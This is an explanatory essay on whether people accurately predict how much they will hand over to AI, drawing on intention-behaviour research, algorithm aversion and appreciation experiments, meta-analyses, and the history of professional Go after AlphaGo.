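# How well people predict what they will hand over to AI

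## What it means to hand something to a machine, and how a prediction about it is tested

Most people can name something they would not leave to a computer, such as a prison sentence, a medical diagnosis, the care of a parent or the writing of a love song. Governments and companies draw up similar lists. Psychologists and economists can now check whether such statements predict what people later do, because AI systems that write, advise and act have become common enough. The answer also bears on gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions, without any sudden seizure of power. The objection that people will stop handing things over long before that point is only as strong as their ability to predict where they will stop.

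In January 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a gathering of developers that he had resolved not to give Codex, his company's coding agent, full access to his computer, but gave in after two hours. (An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, while a plain chatbot only answers questions.) The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule* reports that he gave in because "the agent seems to really do reasonable things", and that he expects other users are doing the same. The anecdote is a useful example, but Altman sells Codex, so a story about how its quality overcame his caution is also good advertising, and the account of his resolution is his own, given after he had broken it.

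### Roles, decisions and culture

People can hand a machine a role, a decision or a part of culture. A role is a post that someone holds. A decision is a choice, and the person who really makes it may not be the one who holds the post. Altman, for example, kept his job but gave up a stream of decisions, such as which file to change and which command to run. Handing over a part of culture means letting a machine set the style, taste or teaching in some field. Nobody holds that as a post, and there is often no moment when anyone chooses to give it away.

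A role and the decisions made in it can pass to machines separately. A court can keep all its judges while their sentences come to follow a computer's risk score. In Go, people still compete for the human titles, though professionals now study with engines, which are programs that play and analyse the game. So a person who says "there will never be an AI judge" may be right about the role but badly wrong about the decisions.

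Delegation means letting an AI system carry out a task or make a decision that a person would otherwise have handled, as when a bank lets software approve loans overnight. Deference means adopting the system's judgement in place of one's own while formally keeping the decision, as when a loan officer signs whatever the software recommends. Deference is harder to see from outside, because the officer's signature is on the form whether or not the officer exercised any judgement. Deference isn't always a mistake. The term over-reliance covers only the cases where someone accepts an AI system's output when it is wrong.

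A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose when nothing depends on the answer. A self-prediction is a forecast of what they will actually do. The two can differ, as when a man wants to write his own condolence letters but knows he won't. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) argues that much research on delegation collects stated preferences, often from surveys and imagined scenarios, and that these may not match decisions in a live task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people would pass to AI agents, acknowledges that its own results have this limitation, since its participants judged hypothetical situations and their answers may change once they encounter real errors and benefits.

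People can be wrong about what they delegate now, what they will delegate later, and what other people would delegate. Suppose an office manager says that she does not let a chatbot write her reports, that she never will, and that her staff would not either. Researchers could check the first claim, which describes the present, against a log of her computer. To test the second, they would have to wait and then check on her again. The third requires data on her staff, and she could get it wrong even if she knows herself very well. Altman's guess about other users is a claim of this third kind. These mistakes are easy to confuse. For example, if people hide their present use out of embarrassment, a careless survey will make them seem unable to predict their future use.

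Even careful work can treat a stated preference as a report of current use. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) claims that people believe they use AI less than they do. Its evidence is that one group said it would prefer AI's help on 33% of simple tasks, while a different group used it on 47%. The comparison is informative, but nobody in it described their own current use.

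### Two measures

Weight of advice measures deference. A person makes a first estimate of some quantity, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 beans, a program estimates 140, and the person moves to 130. The weight of advice is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between the first guess and the advice, which here is 30/40, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they split the difference, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It also doesn't measure whether moving was wise. If the jar actually holds 110 beans, the person's error grew from 10 to 20.

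Experimenters can use the measure to compare sources. If people give the same advice a weight of 0.45 when told it comes from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it comes from a person, they show algorithm appreciation. Algorithm aversion is choosing human judgement over an algorithm that performs at least as well. The two terms are not exact opposites, because aversion as defined here depends on how well the algorithm performs, while appreciation depends only on the stated source.

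The measure for delegation is the prediction gap, which is the observed rate minus the predicted rate. If 30 of 100 clerks say they will let an AI agent answer routine letters, and a month later 45 do, the gap is +15 percentage points. If only 20 do, the gap is −10 percentage points. A positive gap means people handed over more than they predicted.

The gap is a net figure, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that of those 45 clerks who used the agent, 15 had predicted they would and 30 had predicted they wouldn't. Another 15 clerks had predicted they would use it but didn't. In total, 45 clerks misjudged themselves, but the gap is only 15. If only 15 of the clerks who predicted they wouldn't use the agent had used it, the gap would have been zero, with 30 clerks wrong. Measuring the gap in points also hides where the forecast started. A rise from 2% to 17% and a rise from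 70% to 85% give the same gap, although people who forecast 2% had almost ruled out using the agent.

### Why stated intentions miss

Intentions predict behaviour only moderately well in general, not just with AI. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, cite a 2002 review by Sheeran that pooled 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they later did, where 1 would be a perfect match. They estimate that people act on their intentions about half the time. Correlations may overstate the effect of intentions, since the same circumstances can shape both the intention and the act. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, therefore gathered 47 experimental tests in which researchers changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. A medium-to-large change in intentions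 produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour, about 0.36 of a standard deviation.

In studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, people failed to do what they intended much more often than they did what they had intended not to do. *Implementation intentions* (2015) reports from Sheeran's review of these studies that a median of 47% of people who intended to act did not, while a median of 7% of people who intended not to act did. On those figures, "I would never" is a much better forecast than a promise to act, and people like Altman are rare.

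That is a problem for the idea that people hand over more than they expect to, but the finding may not apply to AI. Exercise and screening take effort, so someone who resolves not to do them can keep that resolution by doing nothing. With an AI agent, it often takes effort to abstain. Someone who resolves to keep writing her own letters therefore seems more like someone who resolves to keep running, and 47% would be the closer figure. Sheeran and Webb report that tempting alternatives, second thoughts at the moment of acting, and habit can derail an intention, which fits this reading. They also report that experience with a behaviour makes intentions better predictors of it at first, but worse predictors once the behaviour has become automatic. Health studies can't settle whether the same is true of using AI.

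Economists face a related problem when they ask what people would pay for something. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, analysed 29 experimental studies, and their result is usually summarised as showing that people overstate by a factor of about three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, re-examined the data and found 16 apparent coding errors. They also found two ratios above 25, both from a single study that had used an open question to get the hypothetical sum and an auction to get the real one. They then assembled their own set of 28 studies, including only those that used the same method for both sums. The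 median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 1.35, an overstatement of about a third, though a few very large ratios pulled the mean up to 2.60.

This bias could make a forecast of AI use too low or too high, depending on what the researcher asks people to value. The human premium is the extra amount people will pay or give up to have something made or done by a person. If people overstate it, as they overstate other values, they will buy more machine-made things than their answers implied. But they may also overstate what they would pay for an AI assistant, and a forecast based on those answers would be too high.

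A third line of research concerns changes in taste. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) argue that people foresee which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. Their clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack to be delivered a week later. Among workers who were hungry when they chose and expected to be hungry at delivery, 78% picked an unhealthy snack. Among those who had eaten and expected to have eaten at delivery, 26% did. Among those who had just eaten but expected to be hungry at delivery, 56% did. This last group saw that hunger would change what they wanted, but allowed for only 30 of the 52 percentage points separating the other two groups.

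The model behind this is short. Let u(c, s) be the satisfaction a person gets from consuming c in state s, where the state might be hunger or long habit. A person now in state s′ who tries to predict her satisfaction in state s arrives at

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

Her prediction is correct if α = 0, and if α = 1 she expects her future tastes to be the same as her present ones. Any value above 0 is projection bias. The pattern holds for slow changes as well as for choices about lunch. Healthy people rated the quality of life on chronic dialysis at 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while dialysis patients rated their own at 0.56.

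Applied to AI, the model implies that a person who has never worked with an agent relies too much on her current tastes when she forecasts. If using agents makes people more comfortable with them, she will expect some of that change but too little, and the prediction gap will be positive. But use may not have that effect. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as an apparent exception to their rule, because people expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated instead. Machine-written prose could conceivably wear on readers in the same way, and people would then hand over less than they forecast.

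### What a fair test needs

A prediction about AI can fail for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge, and a fair test has to rule those out. The researcher must record the prediction beforehand, because a person who now uses a chatbot every day may sincerely remember expecting to, even if they did not. But recording a prediction can influence behavior, since people who have just announced a preference may act to stay consistent with it. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues took their predictions from a separate sample, so they could not tell which individuals were wrong.

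The people who make the predictions and the people whose use of AI is measured have to be comparable, and random assignment is the surest way to achieve this. The participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* were mostly frequent users of AI who knew a lot about it, so comparing their answers with the general public's behavior would mix differences between the groups with errors in prediction. Researchers can also use a survey experiment, which gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question, to measure how answers differ when one group is asked what they would prefer and another what they will do.

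The prediction and the behavior must also concern the same task. Murphy and colleagues showed how much of an apparent bias can come from measuring the two differently. It is more tempting to do this with AI, where a poll may ask about "AI in medicine" and the usage data may record people asking a chatbot about a rash. It also matters who made the choice. If an employer orders its staff to use an agent, their use is weak evidence of whether they foresaw their own choices.

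The hardest condition to meet is that the AI match the quality the forecaster had in mind. A driver might have said in 2016 that she would not trust a car to drive itself, then ridden in a self-driving car in 2026. She may still have been right about herself if she meant the cars of 2016, because using a strong system does not refute a forecast about a weak one. If she had said she would never do it however safe the cars became, her ride would prove her wrong. If she had meant that no car would be good enough by 2026, her mistake was about engineering. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if the survey question describes the system and its record.

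Altman's case may not meet this condition. Codex can hardly have improved much in two hours, but he said he gave way because the agent behaved sensibly, which suggests that he expected it to behave worse when he made his rule. It is unclear from his account whether he misjudged his own resolve or the software.

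## The belief that people would resist algorithms, 1954 to 2019

For decades, psychologists who studied judgement expected people to make the opposite mistake from Altman's and refuse a machine's help even when it did better than they could. This expectation goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of forecasting outcomes such as a student's grades or whether a prisoner would violate parole. In the clinical method, an expert studies the case and forms a judgement, while in the statistical method, a formula combines facts about the case. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that the formulas outperformed the experts. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of forecasts about health and behaviour and found that formulas did about 10%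 better on average.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces the idea that people distrust algorithms to the discussion section of Meehl's book, which describes how sceptically experts received such findings. Other scholars told similar stories, and Daniel Kahneman retold Meehl's in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Researchers in the field accepted these stories for decades before anyone tested them.

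Dietvorst and colleagues also list possible reasons for the reluctance that scholars had collected. People might think that formulas can't learn, that they can't treat a person as an individual, that they are dehumanising, or that it is unethical to let them make important decisions. The first reason described the fixed formulas of the 1970s fairly well, but it describes most AI today poorly. Better machines would not remove the ethical objection, because it doesn't depend on how good the machine is.

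Meehl's clinicians are weak evidence about people in general, because they had spent years training in the skill that the formula could replace, and most people have no such skill to defend. These stories also don't record what the clinicians expected to do later. They show that professionals resisted, but other people used them to forecast how everyone else would behave.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

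Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments to find out when people reject a better forecaster. In the first, 361 participants in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and forecast how well each had done as a percentile among classmates. The researchers told them that a statistical model, built from the records of hundreds of students, could also make these forecasts using the same facts.

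The experimenters then randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results. A third did both, and the last skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. The choice applied to all ten, and each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

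The model was better than the participants but not very good. In the admissions task, its forecasts correlated with the true results at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. In the first experiment, people would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10 by using the model and $1.38 by using their own forecasts.

People who had watched the model were much less likely to choose it. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw forecasts from both the model and a human, and 610 of them (83%) saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to bet on the model. Seeing a person's mistakes had no comparable effect. Participants who had watched themselves make mistakes were about as willing to rely on themselves as before.

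The size of the effect varied a lot. In a second task, participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues ran this version with 410 people online and then again with 1,036, partly because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. The correlation between watching both forecasters and rejecting the model, calculated from their test statistics, was 0.38 in the first admissions experiment but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline experiments. In the larger airline experiment, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right. Most of these participants chose the model whether or not they had seen it perform, though the share was lower among those who had (55%) than among those who had not (63%).

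People seem to hold a machine's errors against it more than they hold their own against themselves. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched it expected about 15. It got 6 right. Participants also overrated themselves. They expected to get about 17 states right before trying and about 8 afterward, but got about 2. Expectations of both forecasters fell by about half, yet only the model lost supporters, so disappointment can't fully explain why people turned away from it.

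This suggests one way people could hand over less than they expect. Someone who has only heard that a model is good will probably overestimate how long she would keep using it after seeing it fail. Altman, by contrast, handed over more to Codex than he had expected. Dietvorst and colleagues thought that people would be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see, as when a doctor consults one out of the patient's sight.

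### The forecast that researchers got wrong

Before seeing any mistakes, participants in Dietvorst's experiments either preferred the model or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues point out that the experiments therefore don't prove that people distrust algorithms in general, although later writers often cited them as if they did.

Logg and colleagues tested the general claim by measuring weight of advice. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound below the true weight, and guessed again. Half the participants read that the advice was the average estimate of people in an earlier study, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from those people's estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged the estimates. The researchers repeated the comparison with forecasts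 of songs' positions in the Billboard chart, and of how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would find a potential date.

| What people estimated | Participants | Weight of advice, algorithm label | Weight of advice, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| A stranger's view of a potential date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
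| A person's weight, with the human advice from one participant | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In every case, even dating, people relied more on advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Another 52 people could choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant for the weight estimate, and 39 chose the algorithm.

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to forecast the result of the dating experiment. They recruited the researchers through personal requests and the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. The researchers saw the materials and read how people usually respond to advice, and a more accurate forecast gave them a better chance of winning $100. They predicted that participants would give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but participants had given it about 0.11 less. Senior researchers did no better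 than graduate students.

This is the best early evidence that people underestimate how much others defer to machines. The test is quite clean, because the forecast and the behaviour concerned the same task and measure, and the forecasters had a reason to be accurate. However, the researchers forecast other people's behaviour, not their own. They also knew a literature full of stories about resistance, so their error may come more from their reading than from a blind spot most people share. And they forecast only the dating task, where an algorithm seems most out of place, so they might have done better on the song chart task.

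The researchers got the difference between two weights wrong, but they could have underestimated the influence of the algorithm or overestimated the influence of other people. Only the first would be a prediction gap in the sense used here.

A similar belief turns up in business. *Not So Averse After All* (Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz, 2025) found that practitioners presumed their superiors to be more sceptical of algorithmic support. This presumption didn't affect whether they used an algorithm's forecast, but it suggests that the belief that other people resist algorithms has spread well beyond psychology departments, whether or not the superiors are sceptical.

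### Experts and people defending their own estimate

Logg and colleagues found two situations in which the preference for algorithms weakened, one of which was when people could rely on their own estimate instead. Using Dietvorst's airline task, they had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, before seeing any results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Dietvorst's experiments showed the same pattern, with people more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. Part of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore probably people's ordinary high opinion of themselves.

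Expertise mattered more. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in American national security with 301 members of the public on four tasks: the weight estimate, a forecast of Tesla's sales, and two geopolitical forecasts, one about sanctions for a cyber attack and one about when Britain would begin to leave the European Union. The public gave more weight to advice labelled algorithmic. The professionals gave little weight to advice whatever its label, and less than the 0.30 or so typical of such studies.

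This made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice came from people, but the public did better than the professionals when it came from an algorithm. The advice put the chance of the cyber sanctions at only 12%, and they were imposed, so the professionals were right to resist it in that case. The two groups also differed in many ways besides expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for example). Still, the result suggests that Meehl's clinicians may have resisted formulas partly because experts resist advice in general.

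Even the public deferred to algorithms only up to a point. In another experiment, with 671 people, the algorithm averaged the estimates of 314 others, while the human adviser was one person picked at random from the same pool. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the algorithm's figure a weight of 1, adopting it outright, and the single person's a weight of 0.5. They gave the algorithm 0.34 and the person 0.24, so they preferred the algorithm but still used it far too little.

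### Why the experiments disagree

By 2019 there was good evidence both that people reject better algorithms and that they prefer them. One reason is that the experiments compared the machine with different people. Logg's participants weighed an algorithm against members of the public, while most other researchers have compared the machine with an expert such as a doctor. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants. They measured how much more favourably people responded to AI than to humans, in standard deviations (d), so a negative value means people favoured humans. The average was −0.21, a small aversion to AI. In their analysis files, the figure is −0.27 where the human was an expert and 0.01 where the human was not. The human was an expert in 81% of the results. Some of that aversion could be sound judgement,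 since a good expert may deserve more trust than a given algorithm.

Another reason is that researchers measure different acts. Dietvorst asked people to choose one forecaster and give up the other, whereas Logg mostly let people blend the advice with their own view. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, used this difference to explain why earlier studies disagreed about the effect of feedback. In tasks where people forecast from a set of facts, like the admissions task, studies had found that people favour algorithms until they see how the forecasts turn out, and then favour humans. Studies had found the reverse in time-series tasks, where people extend a series of past values such as a sales record. But the time-series studies had given people advice, while the others had asked them to choose. When Harvey and De Baets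 asked people to choose in a time-series task, the contradiction disappeared. They also found that showing people how accurate each kind of forecast had been could cancel the effect of feedback.

The two acts correspond roughly to delegation and deference, so a person's answer about one is a poor predictor of the other. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) report in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* that the kind of adviser people prefer doesn't predict how they use the advice.

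Kotzian and colleagues think the usual method exaggerates aversion to algorithms. People asked to abandon a forecast they made themselves may cling to it because it is theirs and they know how they made it. The study instead gave practitioners two ready-made forecasts, one from a human and the other from either a second human or an algorithm, and asked them to form a judgement from the two. It found very little aversion, but an algorithm's lead in accuracy had to be much larger than a human's before participants noticed it. The design resembles the position of a senior manager who receives forecasts from subordinates. It is less like that of a doctor or a judge, who has usually formed a view before seeing the software's.

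### Keeping the last word

People also mind AI less when they keep some control over it. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, AI with extensive autonomy averages −0.28, while AI with limited autonomy averages −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A designer who wanted people to accept an algorithm could therefore let them adjust its output a little, though whether this leaves them in control depends on what they can change.

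Suppose an admissions officer is allowed to move a model's percentile forecast by up to five points, and the school admits everyone forecast to be above the 80th percentile. Her adjustment can change the outcome only for applicants whose original forecast is between 75 and 85. If the forecasts are spread evenly over the scale, that is one applicant in ten. She reads every file and can alter every number, so she may well feel that the decisions are hers, even though the model's forecast alone determines the outcome for the other nine.

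The arrangement has some merit because it directs the officer's attention to applicants near the admission line, for whom a small error matters most. If her forecasts are as poor as those of Dietvorst's participants, giving her more freedom would probably make admissions worse. But a right to adjust protects against bad decisions only if the adjustments can be large enough to reverse them. If the model places an applicant far too low, at 40, the officer can see the mistake but cannot change the outcome. The people who set the five-point limit and the admission line have more influence over admissions than she does.

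Logg's participants had much more control. They could ignore the advice completely, and on average they moved their estimates less than halfway towards it, even though following it more closely would have made them somewhat more accurate.

### What the decision is about

Researchers have also explained the disagreement by subject matter. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann argued in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people's aversion to algorithms depends on the task. Longoni and colleagues wrote about medicine in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and Bigman and Gray wrote about ethics in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018).

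The pooled results fit the claim about moral decisions better than the one about medicine. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.45 for law and public safety and −0.40 for social welfare, both areas where a decision can wrong somebody. Healthcare averaged −0.19, not reliably different from the −0.12 for business operations. These categories are broad, and healthcare covers both booking an appointment and choosing an operation, so its average could mask strong resistance to some medical uses.

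Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a more ambitious explanation in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, which pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI for a task only if they think AI is more capable at it than humans and that the task doesn't need personal treatment. The average effect size was 0.27 in favour of AI where both conditions held, and 0.50 in favour of humans elsewhere. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales and estimating a painting's age as examples of tasks where people tend to prefer AI.

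The theory fits the averages but is less reliable for any particular case. Coders rated the tasks for capability and personal treatment, and participants may have seen the tasks differently. Results also vary where both conditions hold. In Qin and colleagues' supplement, with eight outliers removed, the range expected to contain 80% of true effects for these tasks runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so some would still produce aversion. The supplement also reports that knowing whether a task was analytical or emotional did not help to predict when people would prefer AI, which agrees with Logg's dating experiment.

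If capability matters this much, many people who refuse to use AI are probably like the driver who meant only the cars of 2016, and will change their minds if they come to think the machines are better. The wish for personal treatment could last longer. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, people were slightly less averse to AI that took account of a person's individuality (−0.13 compared with −0.24), but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

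Attitudes have also changed over time. Zehnle and colleagues' average was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards. The researchers who wrongly forecast Logg's result had reason to expect aversion, since the typical experiment of their day found it. Their mistake was to apply that finding to a case with a different human comparison and a different measure. The newest studies in the pool date from 2023, so the pool provides little evidence about AI agents.

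Neither meta-analysis settles whether people hand over more than they say they would. Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, which suggests that people act less favourably towards AI than they talk. Zehnle and colleagues argue that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, which suggests the opposite. But in their data, no single feature of realism makes a reliable difference. Studies with a behavioural measure averaged −0.14 and the rest −0.23, while studies in the field averaged −0.25 and the rest −0.21. Only 21 of the 440 results came from the field. All of these comparisons are between studies of different people, so they don't show whether anyone who said they would refuse a machine later used one.

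## Go after AlphaGo, 2016 to 2026

Most of those experiments lasted a few minutes and involved people with little stake in the task. Go provides longer-term evidence because the whole profession has worked alongside stronger machines for ten years, and archives record its games move by move.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White gets a few points for moving second, and a weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap.

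### What people expected before March 2016

A computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the same methods failed at Go. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech account of the AlphaGo match, gives the usual reasons. A typical position has about 35 possible moves in chess and about 250 in Go. Programmers could also get a rough score for a chess position by counting the pieces left, but in Go every stone has the same value.

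The Asia Business Daily's *Human Imagination* recalls a firm and very old belief that no technology would ever surpass human skill at Go. Specialists were less sure. Rémi Coulom, who had devised the search method that brought programs up to the level of strong amateurs, said in 2014 that it might take ten years for a computer to win without a handicap. AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, did so about a year and a half later, in October 2015, when it won all five official games against Fan Hui, the European champion. Fortune (2016) described this as something "previously thought to be impossible for computers".

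Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, looked through Fan Hui's games against AlphaGo, judged the program to be about as good as a top amateur, and predicted that he would beat it by a wide margin. DeepMind trained AlphaGo for another five months, and in March 2016 it beat Lee four games to one. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) claims the victory came a decade before many experts thought possible. He runs DeepMind and has an interest in the claim, but Coulom's answer supports it.

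These forecasts all concern the strength of machines. Lee's was a mistake about engineering, based on games that an older version of the program had played, and it did not cover what he would hand over to a stronger version. But people in Go also forecast consequences. Shin Jin-seo, today's top-ranked player, remembers them saying at first that AI would ruin the game, in an interview with the Seoul newspaper 서울신문, *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026).

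### What passed to the engines and what did not

AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, and after three days of training it beat the older program 100 to 0. From 2017 other programmers released similar engines that anyone could run at home. Many professionals now study with KataGo, a free engine by the American programmer David Wu. For any position, it estimates each side's chance of winning and the likely margin in points, and marks its preferred move with a blue spot.

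Shin Jin-seo uses engines to study his opponents and to find his own weaknesses. In the same interview he said that the leading players have memorised most of the blue spots, that everyone is playing more like an engine, and that a player who stops improving falls behind. He thinks the winner is the player who has best absorbed the engine's moves into a style of his own, not the one who imitates it best. He also said that the hard part of world finals is keeping the opponent from reading one's preparation.

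Lee is gloomier. He told Michelle Kim, who was reporting for MIT Technology Review, that he learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (quoted in Matovic, 2026, *Article*, a thread on a computer chess forum). Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, told Kim that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the engines' moves.

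Go professionals still choose every move in tournament games, but they defer to engines when they prepare. A player may drop an opening she grew up with because the engine rates it two points lower. Because many players do this, opening theory now comes from engines rather than from schools and famous players. Players never made that decision together, and probably few felt free to refuse. A player who vowed in 2015 to keep her own openings could have done so, but she would probably have lost games because of it. If she switched instead, that would be weak evidence that she had misjudged what she wanted.

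According to Kim's report, engines also greatly helped female professionals, who had long been the underdogs of the game. One player told Kim that when she checked the leading men's games with an engine, she saw how often they made mistakes. A member of the chess forum objected that engines haven't narrowed the gap between men and women in chess, so the effect may depend on how unequal access to good teaching was beforehand.

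The human game survived, and sponsors still pay the players. Shin Jin-seo received 50 million won, about $36,000, for each game he played in an exhibition match in July 2026, before any bonus for winning. Viewers now follow an engine's estimate of who is ahead, much as football fans follow the score. Shin considers this a gain for a game that outsiders found hard to read. Lee retired in 2019 and told an interviewer in 2024 that the old awe of creativity had faded, but even he has softened. "The human game can continue," he said in March 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*.

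So the early forecast of ruin was too pessimistic, and people handed less of the playing over to machines than the pessimists expected. Professional Go isn't thriving everywhere, though. Shin Jin-seo says that many Korean tournaments have disappeared and that four or five Korean players are barely managing to compete with China. He does not blame AI for this, and the interview doesn't contain enough evidence to tell whether AI is a cause.

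Chess engines have outplayed the best humans for far longer than Go programs have, yet human chess has flourished online as a spectator sport. The Go player and teacher Vazquez Nuñez guesses in a 2026 essay that no more than a few hundred people at a time watch the yearly computer chess championship, although its games are better. Spectators evidently want to watch people compete, nerves and blunders included. Anyone who predicted in 1997 that spectators would lose interest in human chess champions was wrong, and the same prediction later failed in Go.

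### Whether the players got better

Professionals' deference to the engines looks like ordinary study with a very good teacher if they have learned from them, but if they only repeat what they have memorised, they have given up more than they gained. Researchers have tried to settle which is true by measuring the moves professionals play.

In 2023 Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. (The lead author, Minkyu Shin, is not the player.) They had KataGo pick its own best move in each position and compared it with the human's. The decision quality index of a move is

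100 − (win rate after the engine's best move − win rate after the human's move)

with both win rates in per cent. If the best move gives a 54% chance of winning and the player's move gives 51%, the player has thrown away 3 points and the move scores 97. A move that matches the engine's scores 100.

Quality stayed fairly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues note that other research groups have since confirmed the rise.

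They also measured novelty. In each game they found the first move that produced a sequence not already in their database, and subtracted its move number from 60. Games that departed from the record earlier therefore scored higher, with a departure at move 10 scoring 50. Novelty fell for decades, as expected, since a growing record makes it harder to play something new early. It then jumped when the engines arrived.

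To connect the two findings, the researchers estimated how the quality of a move depended on when someone played it and on whether it was the novel move of its game. They adjusted for the player and for the stage of the game. Setting ordinary moves from before the engines at zero, their estimates give these averages:

| | Before the engines | After the engines |
|---|---|---|
| The first novel move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
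| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Trying a new move used to lower a professional's win rate by about 0.6 points on average, and it now lowers it by about 0.1. This change can't directly explain much of the general improvement, because each game has only one novel move among the sixty that the researchers examined. Novel moves improved nearly twice as much as the rest, but they account for only about 3% of the average gain. Novelty could matter more if a new move leads to positions that both sides then play better, which the estimates can't show. The paper's title implies a larger role for novelty, but the researchers leave open whether it caused the improvement.

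They ran five tests to check whether memorisation explained the improvement. First, they dropped the moves that matched the engine's first choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the remaining moves had still improved. Much of that 40% must predate the engines, since the data go back to 1950, so a match alone is not a sign of copying. Second, they looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent in the database, which should make exact recall useless, yet the quality of these moves had also risen. Third, they looked only at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's preferred line, and these had improved as well.

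New moves still came earlier when the researchers counted only those that differed from the engine's choice. In a final test, they generated 600,000 moves from games an engine played against itself and inserted them into the record just before 2016, so that a move copied from an engine would no longer count as new. The trend hardly changed. Their conclusion, that memorisation cannot be the sole explanation, still allows for it to explain most of the trend.

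Vazquez Nuñez, writing as tuesdaybornwhale in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, thinks memorization explains most of the rise in the index, though she accepts that the index measures roughly what it should. The 2023 study covers only the first 60 moves of a game because an earlier paper by some of the same researchers had found that play improved only up to that point. A full game runs to about 240 moves, and she says the first 60 are almost never decisive. She says that in a typical tournament game she makes no more than five to ten real decisions in those 60 moves and plays the rest from memory.

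Her main objection is that the tests treat Go like chess. Chess players memorise positions of the whole board, so a new move takes both sides out of what they know. Go players memorise local patterns, called joseki, in the corners and along the sides, and these hardly affect one another early on. Two familiar patterns in opposite corners can therefore produce a board that nobody has seen. In one of her own practice games, for example, the position at move 7 matched none in a database of 80,000 games, but every move up to move 36 was one that the player had memorised in its local setting.

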